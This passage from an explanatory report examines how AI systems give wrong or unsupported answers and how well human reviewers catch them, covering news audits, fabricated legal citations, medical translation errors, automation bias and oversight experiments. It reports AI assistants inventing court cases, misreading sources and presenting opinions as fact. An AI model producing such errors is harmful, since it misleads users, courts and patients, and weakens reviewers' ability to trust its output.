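Most wrong answers on *AA-Omniscience* and *SimpleQA Verified* are failures of knowledge. The question about Matija Radović is easy to understand, but few people know the answer. The model's training data may still contain it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test without search in which Wikipedia supports every answer, so the models have probably encountered the facts during training. A wrong answer on that test suggests that the model failed to recall a fact it had encountered. Giving a wrong answer instead of abstaining is also a failure of factual care, which scoring rules that reward guessing may encourage.

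Lack of knowledge explains much less of the *Cancer-Myth* results. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell 59 percentage points short of a perfect score, and a general warning closed 47 points of that gap. Such a warning can hardly teach a model the facts behind several hundred cancer myths, so Gemini must already have had most of the facts it needed. Lack of knowledge explains none of the errors in the belief test, because the prompt contains the answer. When a model states a conclusion more broadly than the text it was given, the error also comes from how it reads or writes.

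A search engine can supply facts that a model lacks. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced an OpenAI test of 4,326 questions, and GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of them correctly from memory. For the New York Times, the company Oumi ran the same questions through Google's AI Overviews, the answers that appear above Google's search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the answers were correct with Gemini 2 and 91% after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The models differ, so search may not account for the whole gain, but a gain that large is hard to explain without it.

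Search doesn't help if the model misreads what it finds. Asked about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the right website, which listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but Google answered that there was no record of his induction. Asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it again found the right page but named the Neuse instead of the Little River.

Search may not correct a false presupposition. If someone with colorectal cancer asks how to manage social life with a permanent colostomy, the search engine may return good advice on that, although many patients with this cancer never need a permanent one. To find the correction, the model would have to question whether the colostomy would be permanent before it searched.

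Jackson and colleagues point out that a model also needs some knowledge to search well, for instance to interpret an acronym. They suggest that a model with modest knowledge but a low hallucination rate can suit this kind of work, because it guesses less and can pass on questions it can't answer. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of their questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

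In Oumi's test, the linked pages that should help a person check an answer did not fully support 37% of the correct answers before the upgrade and 56% afterwards. Combined with the accuracy rates, these figures mean that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%, even though accuracy rose.

Oumi checked the answers with its own AI model, which also makes mistakes. Google called the study flawed, partly because the test contains errors and differs from what people search for. Those objections apply more to the exact percentages than to the difference between an answer being correct and its links supporting it. A reviewer who opens an answer's links may find nothing that confirms it, even when the answer is right, and would then have to look elsewhere or trust the model.

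## Audits and case reports from systems in use

In the spring of 2025, 22 public broadcasters asked four free, publicly available chatbots the same 30 news questions, and their journalists graded the answers. The questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen to make the models fail. Case reports can show how a wrong answer got past the people who might have stopped it and what happened as a result, but they don't provide an error rate.

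### News answers in 14 languages

The EBU and the BBC led the study, which covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Typical questions were "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Eighteen of the broadcasters translated the questions into their own languages. In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. The table shows the percentage of answers with a significant problem of each kind, and the lowest and highest percentages that any one broadcaster reported. An answer could have several problems. The last row covers only answers that referred to the broadcaster's own content.

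| Significant problem | All answers | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45 | 26 | 67 |
| Sources missing or not supporting the claim | 31 | 14 | 51 |
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20 | 8 | 40 |
| Too little context | 14 | 4 | 24 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Opinion added and credited to the broadcaster | 6 | 2 | 15 |

Much of the sourcing problem came from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. No other assistant had them in more than 24%. Counting every kind of problem, 76% of Gemini's answers had a significant one, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants combined. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

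The wording of the questions may have made the sourcing figures worse. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would add. Gemini often wrote "according to" the broadcaster without linking to any of its articles, and the EBU suspects that the request prompted this. The 45% figure may therefore overstate how often an ordinary user got a seriously flawed answer. The 20% figure for accuracy problems depends much less on how the assistants cited their sources.

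The graders worked for the organizations whose reporting the assistants were using. They knew the subjects well, but their employers had a stake in the result. The EBU used the findings to call for closer regulation of AI companies, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the study, was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The study also did not grade articles by human reporters on the same scale, so it cannot show whether a chatbot's answer is worse than the news story someone might have read instead.

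It also gives no reliable error rates by language, because each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers to the shared questions and some may have graded more strictly than others. Answers in English were more likely than answers overall to include at least one link to a source, a difference that did not depend on the graders' judgment.

### Misread sources and lost speakers

Only some of these problems are failures to handle difficult language. Others involve missing links or outdated facts. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

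Other errors came from misreading a source. A British law made it illegal to sell or supply disposable vapes, but Gemini wrote that buying them would be illegal. A Belgian article said that researchers had recorded 219 weather disasters, had enough information to study 29 of them, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of the 29. ChatGPT took two of these numbers and reported that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 disasters, or 11% instead of 86%.

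When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

An assistant's answer can match its source's wording and still be wrong if it leaves out the speaker and presents an opinion as fact. In an interview, a Czech politician praised NATO membership as the best security guarantee in modern history. Copilot repeated this without attributing it to the politician. It did the same with the White House's explanation of how it had calculated tariffs, which several economists had disputed. A reader who saw only the answer would have no reason to ask whose view it was.

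Gemini also rejected a true presupposition. When broadcasters asked it in Finnish and Portuguese why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that they had not been and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Zhu and colleagues saw models reject valid questions in the same way after being warned about false assumptions.

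The difficulty of a question was a moderate guide to whether the answer would have problems. Not counting sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, as did 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. An editor with limited time could sensibly start with disputed claims and changing numbers. But 14% of answers to "Where is Elon Musk from?" also had a significant problem, so the editor could not safely skip the easy questions.

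Nobody checks such answers before the public reads them, which leaves the checking to readers. The journalists in the study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports on a 2026 survey across 27 markets in which only 4% of respondents said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source.

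### News audits in 2026

The assistants were already improving when the EBU tested them. The BBC had run a similar study in December 2024, and between the two rounds the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. Both fell even though the first round mostly used paid versions and the second used free ones. But the second round probably had fewer questions about developing stories, which assistants handle less well.

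In July 2026 the EBU still cited the 45% figure when it called for regulation, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figure was a year old by then, and ChatGPT's free version had moved to a newer model within months of the test.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of chatbots using 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when it was Russia that had shelled it. Every chatbot corrected that premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time.

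NPR also compared the chatbots with what people would otherwise use, which few audits do. It counted how often each tool left a false story unchallenged. The chatbots did better than ordinary search results, and the AI summaries shown above those results did worse. A quarter of the answers still fell short, but someone who used ordinary search instead of a chatbot would have been more likely to be misled. The questions all concerned propaganda, so these findings don't give an error rate for news in general.

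Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and reported that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error, rising to nearly 52% for Grok.

Forum AI used its own model as the grader, so its figures include that model's mistakes, and a failure on "bias" depends on the grader's standard of neutrality. The company also found that the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. If that holds up, a reviewer who spends less time on polished answers would be neglecting the ones most likely to contain these errors.

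*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a related pattern in which chatbots get the facts right but lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories by failing on context and judgment. A fact-checker could confirm every sentence in such an answer and approve it.

### Legal research tools

The research tools that publishers sell to lawyers search real legal documents before they answer. They still hallucinate in 17% to 33% of their answers, according to a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Magesh and his colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source, even a real case, that did not support its claim.

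Some of their questions contained a false presupposition. One asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the 2015 decision that legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in the United States. She had joined the majority. Lawyers rarely get something that basic wrong, and the researchers chose questions partly to expose weaknesses, so the rate in a law firm's daily work could be lower. The tools they tested also date from 2024.

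Even the lower figure, 17%, would matter to a lawyer who relied on the answers without reading the cases. If errors were independent, a brief that used ten such answers would have about an 84% chance of containing at least one hallucination (1 − 0.83¹⁰). The tool does give the lawyer a link, which makes checking quicker than with an ordinary chatbot.

### Machine translation in hospitals

Error rates in translation depend heavily on the language. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) checked 400 translations of the kind of advice that patients take home. Google Translate kept the overall meaning 94% of the time for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, about 82% each for Korean and Chinese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. One Armenian translation told patients that they could take an anti-tank missile for pain, where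 the English had recommended ibuprofen.

An Armenian speaker would immediately notice the mistaken reference to a missile, but the doctor who printed the sheet could not. The patient might also miss a less absurd mistake, such as a wrong number of tablets.

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) tested Google Translate on 647 sentences from discharge instructions. It translated 92% correctly into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. They judged that 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm. Chinese therefore had a little over twice the error rate of Spanish, but four times the rate of potentially harmful errors. A hospital that allocated its interpreters by error rate alone would give Chinese-speaking patients too little help.

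Both studies tested Google Translate before chatbots became common, so their percentages do not describe current models. The studies are more useful as evidence that a hospital has to test each language separately.

Some translation errors turn questions into statements. The Conversation cites a study in which this happened to about half of all questions in Vietnamese. If a patient's "Should I stop the tablets?" reached a nurse as "I should stop the tablets", the nurse would see a decision instead of a request for advice.

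A one-word change can matter just as much in an asylum case, as it did when a translation tool changed a Pashto speaker's "I" to "we". This one case doesn't show how often such tools make that kind of mistake.

### A refund the airline did not offer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct rule, but Moffatt relied on the answer, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

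Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

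Nobody at Air Canada saw the chatbot's answer before Moffatt did. An employee who later looked at his screenshot admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told him the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. This monitoring took place after release, and only because Moffatt complained.

The Air Canada case is weak evidence of hallucination by a language model, though people often cite it as an example. The airline did not explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer might have come from an outdated script. The case is better evidence of how customers behave, since this customer received a plain answer and did not follow the link, and the tribunal thought that reasonable.

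### Invented cases in court

The best-documented errors are in court filings, because judges write about them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers were opposing an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. They used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

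Supervision here was nominal, because a lawyer had to take responsibility for the filing but neither lawyer checked that the cases existed, which takes a few minutes. The opposing lawyers caught the error. Judge P. Kevin Castel punished the two lawyers more for standing by the mistake than for making it. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

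Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, including a few in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

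The trend depends on the periods compared. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* uses the same database to argue that the problem is accelerating, since the United States had 574 cases in the first half of 2026 and 526 in all of 2025. These findings are compatible if the number of cases peaked early in 2026, well above the previous year's level. Late additions to the database could also shrink the apparent recent fall.

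In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of his British entries to people or companies representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. His collection includes suspected and disputed cases. He warns that the figures do not show which group makes more errors, since that would require knowing how much each group uses AI.

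People who represent themselves in court are usually the only ones who review their filings, and they may not know how to look up a case. Telling them to check a language model's output is therefore much less useful than telling a lawyer to do so.

Some kinds of error are also harder for a reviewer to find than others. LawDistrict, a company that sells legal forms online, sorted 3,609 errors from these cases. According to Legal Reader, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A clerk with a database can catch an invented case without understanding the argument, but catching a misdescription requires reading the decision and comparing it with the claim. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, adds another kind of error, arguments that subtly hurt the client, which checking citations would not reveal.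 Judges and opponents probably notice invented cases more readily than other errors, so invented cases likely make up less than 53% of all errors.

LawDistrict counted more than $1.15 million in fines and other payments. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course, though the judge still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the invented material because they were right on the merits. New York judge Linda Kevins pointed to the harm to others, including the opposing side's lost time and money and the damage to the reputations of judges falsely named as authors.

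Courts have made the same mistake. A federal district court in Mississippi issued a temporary order against a state law that restricted teaching about diversity. The order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, quoted invented passages of the law, and relied on statements by fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the court later acknowledged that the draft should never have gone on the record. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court cancelled a later injunction and gave the case to another judge.

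Few people are better qualified than a judge to review a legal text, but the draft went out without effective review, so supervision was nominal. The appeals court based its decision partly on the invented material, but it also accused the district court of ignoring the governing law.

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." 2,334 decisions over more than three years does look small next to the amount of legal work now done with AI. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at a firm for the summer, said they used AI at work. But nobody knows how many filings relied on AI, so nobody can calculate a rate. The count also leaves out fabrications that no judge noticed or thought worth discussing.

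### The officer and the frog

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing software that writes reports from body camera audio. One report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, according to FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, and the software had treated the film as part of the incident.

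The software may have transcribed the recording correctly, but it got the reference wrong, connecting dialogue about a character in a film to a real officer at the scene. People in the room would not have confused the two, because they could see the television.

Supervision worked when a Utah police department's AI report-writing software made an error, and the error did almost no harm. Law Officer's *Did A Police Officer Turn Into A Frog?* (2026) describes the text as a draft. Police1's *Utah PD testing AI report writing software shares comical error* reports that the department had to make a slight edit. A police sergeant told FOX 13 News that this was when the department learned the importance of correcting such reports.

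The frog error was also about the easiest kind for a reviewer to catch, because the statement was impossible. If the film had been a crime drama, the software might have written that a man at the scene threatened to get his gun. An officer who had been there might remember otherwise, but a supervisor, prosecutor or jury reading the report months later would find the line believable. An officer's ability to catch the frog error is therefore not evidence that officers catch plausible ones.

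The incident became news because it was funny. If the officer had corrected "left hand" to "right hand" instead, the change would not have been reported. Successful checks mostly go unrecorded, while a lawyer's failure to check can appear in a published decision. Case reports therefore make human review look worse than it is, but they also omit errors that nobody found, which makes it look better.

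Because of these gaps, a list like Charlotin's can't show how often lawyers catch invented cases before filing. Suppose AI tools put invented cases into 1,000 drafts and lawyers catch 950 of them. The other 50 reach a court, and judges issue decisions discussing 30 of those. If only 60 drafts contained invented cases and lawyers caught 10, 50 would still reach a court, and judges could still discuss 30. Lawyers caught 95% of the bad drafts in the first example and 17% in the second, but the database would contain 30 decisions in both. To measure the detection rate, law firms would have to log the corrections their lawyers make before filing, and hospitals would have to log changes to draft clinical notes and patient messages.

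## Experiments on whether people notice the errors

Researchers without access to a law firm's or a hospital's correction logs can still measure how often people notice errors by counting how many known wrong answers people accept. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) did this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. The 32 models they tested came out between 2020 and 2023, so the models' error rates are out of date, but the findings about the people who checked the answers may be less so.

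### Five tasks and three outcomes

The models belonged to the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, and they worked on five kinds of task:

- adding two numbers of up to 100 digits
- solving anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the most populous city within a given distance of another city
- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, for example by cutting 15 minutes from each keynote in a conference schedule and moving everything after it

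The researchers gave the models each item in 15 natural phrasings and collected about 4.2 million answers. Software sorted these into correct, incorrect and *avoidant*, which covered refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question.

The earliest models avoided many questions, mostly by producing irrelevant text. Models that developers had refined with instructions and human feedback avoided few questions, so they gave more correct answers and also more incorrect ones. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Anyone can reject irrelevant text, but a supervisor has to check a plausible answer to find out that it is wrong.

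Zhou and colleagues also asked people how hard the items looked, and converted the replies into a scale from 0 to 100 that estimates how often an average person would be expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18 and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50. They then measured difficulty concordance by how sharply a model's success drops as difficulty rises. If success follows an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is x, the score is

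concordance = 100 × x ÷ (x + 1)

A model that solved every item up to difficulty 60 and none beyond it would have perfect concordance. Its supervisor could let it work unchecked up to 60 and give the harder items to people. A model whose success falls steadily from 90% on the easiest items to 10% on the hardest also does worse on harder items, but its supervisor could not safely stop checking at any level of difficulty.

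Most of the models did worse on items that people expected to be hard, but they also failed on very easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest items right in any of the five tasks. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard items, although it was almost perfect on the easier science questions. In a press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the team said that OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had these problems, though both of those models are also old by now.

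### Wrong answers that people accepted

In a second study, Zhou and colleagues showed models' answers to people recruited online. The participants marked each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was to mark a wrong answer as correct, and it was rare only for easy additions and a fairly wide range of anagrams. People can check a solved anagram by crossing off the letters, even if they could not have solved it themselves, but they need a map and population figures to check which city within 98 km of Altea is the largest.

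Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to those questions. Futurism reports that they misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers. By Futurism's description, this includes both correct answers they rejected and wrong answers they accepted, so it does not measure how often they caught errors.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that "relying on human oversight for these systems is a hazard". The evidence for this is strongest for members of the public, because most participants were not experts in what they were judging. A chemist would presumably have caught more of the wrong answers about chemistry.

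We also learn little from the study about the language failures described earlier, since none of its five tasks tests pragmatics. Some of the transformations come closest. In one, the model has to read a retired naval officer's medical history and list his prescribed drugs alphabetically. The history names three drugs that he takes and four others, ibuprofen, naproxen, aspirin and metformin, that he either cannot take or has reacted to badly. A model that missed this difference would produce a list that looked as tidy as the correct one.

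### Doctors checking replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, and that some of the errors had serious implications for safety.

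That result means the physicians caught at most 61 of the 80 errors, or 76%, which would happen if 19 of them missed one error each and the last missed none. The actual rate could be lower, because a physician who caught three of the four errors counts the same as one who caught none. If all four errors were equally hard to spot and every physician had the same chance of spotting each, one physician in 20 would catch all four at a detection rate of about 47% (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). This estimate is rough because there were so few physicians.

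### Doctors checking a language they cannot read

Physicians sometimes use Google Translate to write instructions for patients who do not speak English. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested whether physicians could tell when not to use it. The researchers took 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, deliberately including complicated sentences and words with several meanings, and used Google Translate to translate them into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate.

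Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese then decided, sentence by sentence, whether they would give the translation to a patient. They did this first without help, then again for the same sentences with one of two aids. Thirty-five of them saw a *back-translation*, in which Google Translate had turned the Chinese back into English. The other 30 saw a label with a program's estimate of whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning.

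The table shows shortened versions of some of the sentences, with the percentage of physicians who made the right decision using each aid. "Risk" is the harm that the bilingual physicians thought the translation could do.

| Sentence | Risk | Back-translation | Quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of epilepsy, with three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94 | 53 |
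| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91 | 37 |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated today | Moderate | 89 | 40 |
| A vasovagal response made you faint | Moderate | 80 | 23 |
| You may take Norco, but do not drink or drive | Moderate | 71 | 43 |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31 | 23 |

Back-translation worked far better than the label on the riskier sentences. It turns an error in a language the physician can't read into odd English, which she can judge for herself. With the label, she has to trust another program, which gave its best label to four of the 13 inadequate translations, including two of the nine that carried at least a moderate risk.

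Yet the physicians with quality labels did better overall. Mehandru and colleagues scored each decision by dividing the physician's confidence, from 1 to 5, by five, then adding the result if the decision was right and subtracting it if it was wrong. The label group's average score, expressed as a percentage, rose from 11.2 without help to 19.6 with it, while the back-translation group's rose only from 7.9 to 8.6.

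The labels helped physicians recognize good translations. Back-translation can make a good translation look bad, because the second translation adds errors of its own. It can also hide an error by accidentally undoing it.

Which aid a hospital should prefer depends on how much harm each mistake would do. The physicians were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, so withholding a good translation would deprive the patient of a written reminder. Handing over a bad one could lead the patient to take the wrong drug, so back-translation looks like the better choice for prescriptions, despite its lower overall score. The physicians themselves preferred the labels. Those who used the quality program rated their confidence in using it at 2.6 out of 5, while the other group rated their confidence in using Google Translate at 1.6.

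### Two ways to trust a machine too much

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarizes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice, as when a nurse approves a draft that tells a patient with a brain bleed to lie down. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a patient might ask about her tablets and mention a tight chest in the last line of her message. The draft answers only the question about tablets, and the nurse sends it without going back to the message.

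*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

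*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study that found less deference. Clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, which suggests they overruled it in the rest. Even so, patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that high accuracy is known to worsen automation bias, making clinicians less able to notice the remaining failures. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the same concern about chatbots. A better model may therefore make fewer errors while its reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

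The detection rates above may not apply to everyday work, because errors were common in both experiments. Biro and colleagues planted errors in 22% of the drafts, and 46% of the sentences Mehandru and colleagues chose came out badly. A nurse who sees one bad draft in a hundred may be much less alert. But she would be answering a real patient, which might make her more careful than the volunteers were.

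Telling people to be careful seems to achieve little. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports little success with training about the bias, practice with a system that fails, and reminders to verify. Some people make a mistake even after opening the drug reference that would reveal it, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". A standard warning under a chatbot's reply is unlikely to work better.

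### Why fluent misreadings are hard to spot

None of the studies identified in *Augmentation or erosion?* directly tested whether polished wording makes reviewers more trusting, though the paper calls this a plausible concern.

The evidence is stronger that reviewers struggle when they lack the knowledge to check an answer. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), participants rated their own ability to solve a problem before they saw a model's solution. Some who doubted they could solve it then rated a wrong solution as completely correct. Asking the model whether it was sure was not a reliable check, since in one case it began to apologize for a correct answer.

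A misread message raises a different problem, because the reviewer may have the knowledge to catch the error and still not use it. To notice that a draft has taken a hint literally, she has to go back to the patient's message and work out what the patient meant, which is most of the work of writing the reply herself. An omission is even harder to notice, since nothing in the draft points to what is missing. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Mehandru and colleagues measured how often reviewers catch a missed hint, and the rates for anagrams or antibiotic doses are a poor basis for estimating it.

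### When a person makes the result worse

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people worked with AI. They compared each human-AI combination with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever had done better. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the combinations did significantly worse on average. They tended to do worse on tasks that called for a decision and better on tasks that called for new content. In the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, there was no overall effect.

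The average compares a person working with a model against whichever of the two does better alone, so it does not settle whether to supervise a model. Suppose a nurse alone gives good advice 90% of the time, a model alone 80%, and the nurse reviewing the model's drafts 85%. The analysis counts that as a loss, but patients still get better advice than the model alone would have given them.

Adding a person usually made the AI's results worse when the AI was better at the task than the people, but the combination did better than either alone when the people were better. Review therefore looks most promising where the reviewer is better at the task than the model, and there will be fewer such tasks as models improve. Reviewing a draft involves both deciding and writing, so it does not fit neatly into either of the two kinds of task.

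An experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how a person can lower a model's accuracy. They recruited 192 people online and gave them four questions apiece, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 Turbo for as long as they liked and could change their answers. They knew that the model was usually right but not always. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

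The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Simply copying the model's direct answers would have given them 75%.

Participants got the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, a detection rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have got wrong about 103 of the 576 questions that the model answered correctly. By distrusting correct answers, they introduced more errors than they corrected. A detection rate alone would not show this, because it doesn't count the errors a reviewer introduces.

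The 37.5% figure overstates how often people noticed the errors. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model gave the right answer this time and stuck to it. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Those 40 are only 21% of the questions the model had got wrong.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who consulted a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and suggest that part of the gain arose because participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They may have kept asking because the question was hard, but the result is not evidence that questioning the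 model further helped.

If this explanation is correct, the benefit came from knowledge that the people had and the model lacked. Recchia and colleagues expect that advantage to shrink as models learn more. It will shrink more slowly where the reviewer knows something that isn't in any training text. For example, a nurse may remember that a patient always plays down her pain, and the officer in Heber City knew that nobody had turned into a frog.

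### Aids for reviewers

Making people decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research that Liu and Gao cite. A nurse could mark each message as an emergency, urgent or routine before the draft appears. If she had marked the headache as an emergency, a draft that recommended rest would contradict her judgment and give her a reason to stop. But she would have to read every message properly first, which would take up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

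Answering before consulting the model also does little for someone who has no idea of the answer. Everyone in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues answered first, and their first answers were only slightly better than coin flips. The experiment did not include a comparison group that saw the model's answer first, so it does not show how much difference the order made.

Explanations are a less certain remedy. Liu and Gao cite evidence that they can increase over-reliance, but also evidence that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. So highlighting the sentence in a referral letter that supports a claim should help, because a doctor can compare the two in seconds. A link to a 40-page judgment probably would not help. Highlighting also doesn't show passages the model overlooked. When asked what help they would most like to see, the physicians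 in the translation experiment chose a simple verdict on whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and medically relevant categories of error.

Recchia and colleagues tested whether hearing both sides helps. Half the participants read a model's argument for each of the two answers before they began their conversation. These participants deferred less to the model. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's original answer by about three, compared with about five for the other group. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, but the arguments did not significantly increase the improvement from first answer to last. The arguments did help on questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so someone would need to repeat the result before a hospital relied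 on it.

Recchia and colleagues told half of the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5 Turbo became much more accurate on similar questions by imitating how they questioned it. Those participants were not measurably more accurate than the rest.

In a second experiment, participants could search the web to check long answers by GPT-4, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. A record that an employee looked something up is therefore weak evidence that she would have found a mistake.

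Critiques written by a model have helped people more, at least on easier material. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Saunders and colleagues showed people summaries together with a model's criticisms of them. The people found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided.

A reader can check a criticism of a summary against the original text, but *FindTheFlaws* warns that critiques may help less where a judge needs deep expertise to tell good criticism from bad. It also notes that most experiments record only whether people reject a wrong answer, not whether they find the error. A nurse might reject the draft about the headache because it recommends the wrong dose of a painkiller. If she corrects only the dose, the draft will still wrongly tell the patient to lie down in a dark room.

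## Workplace records of human review

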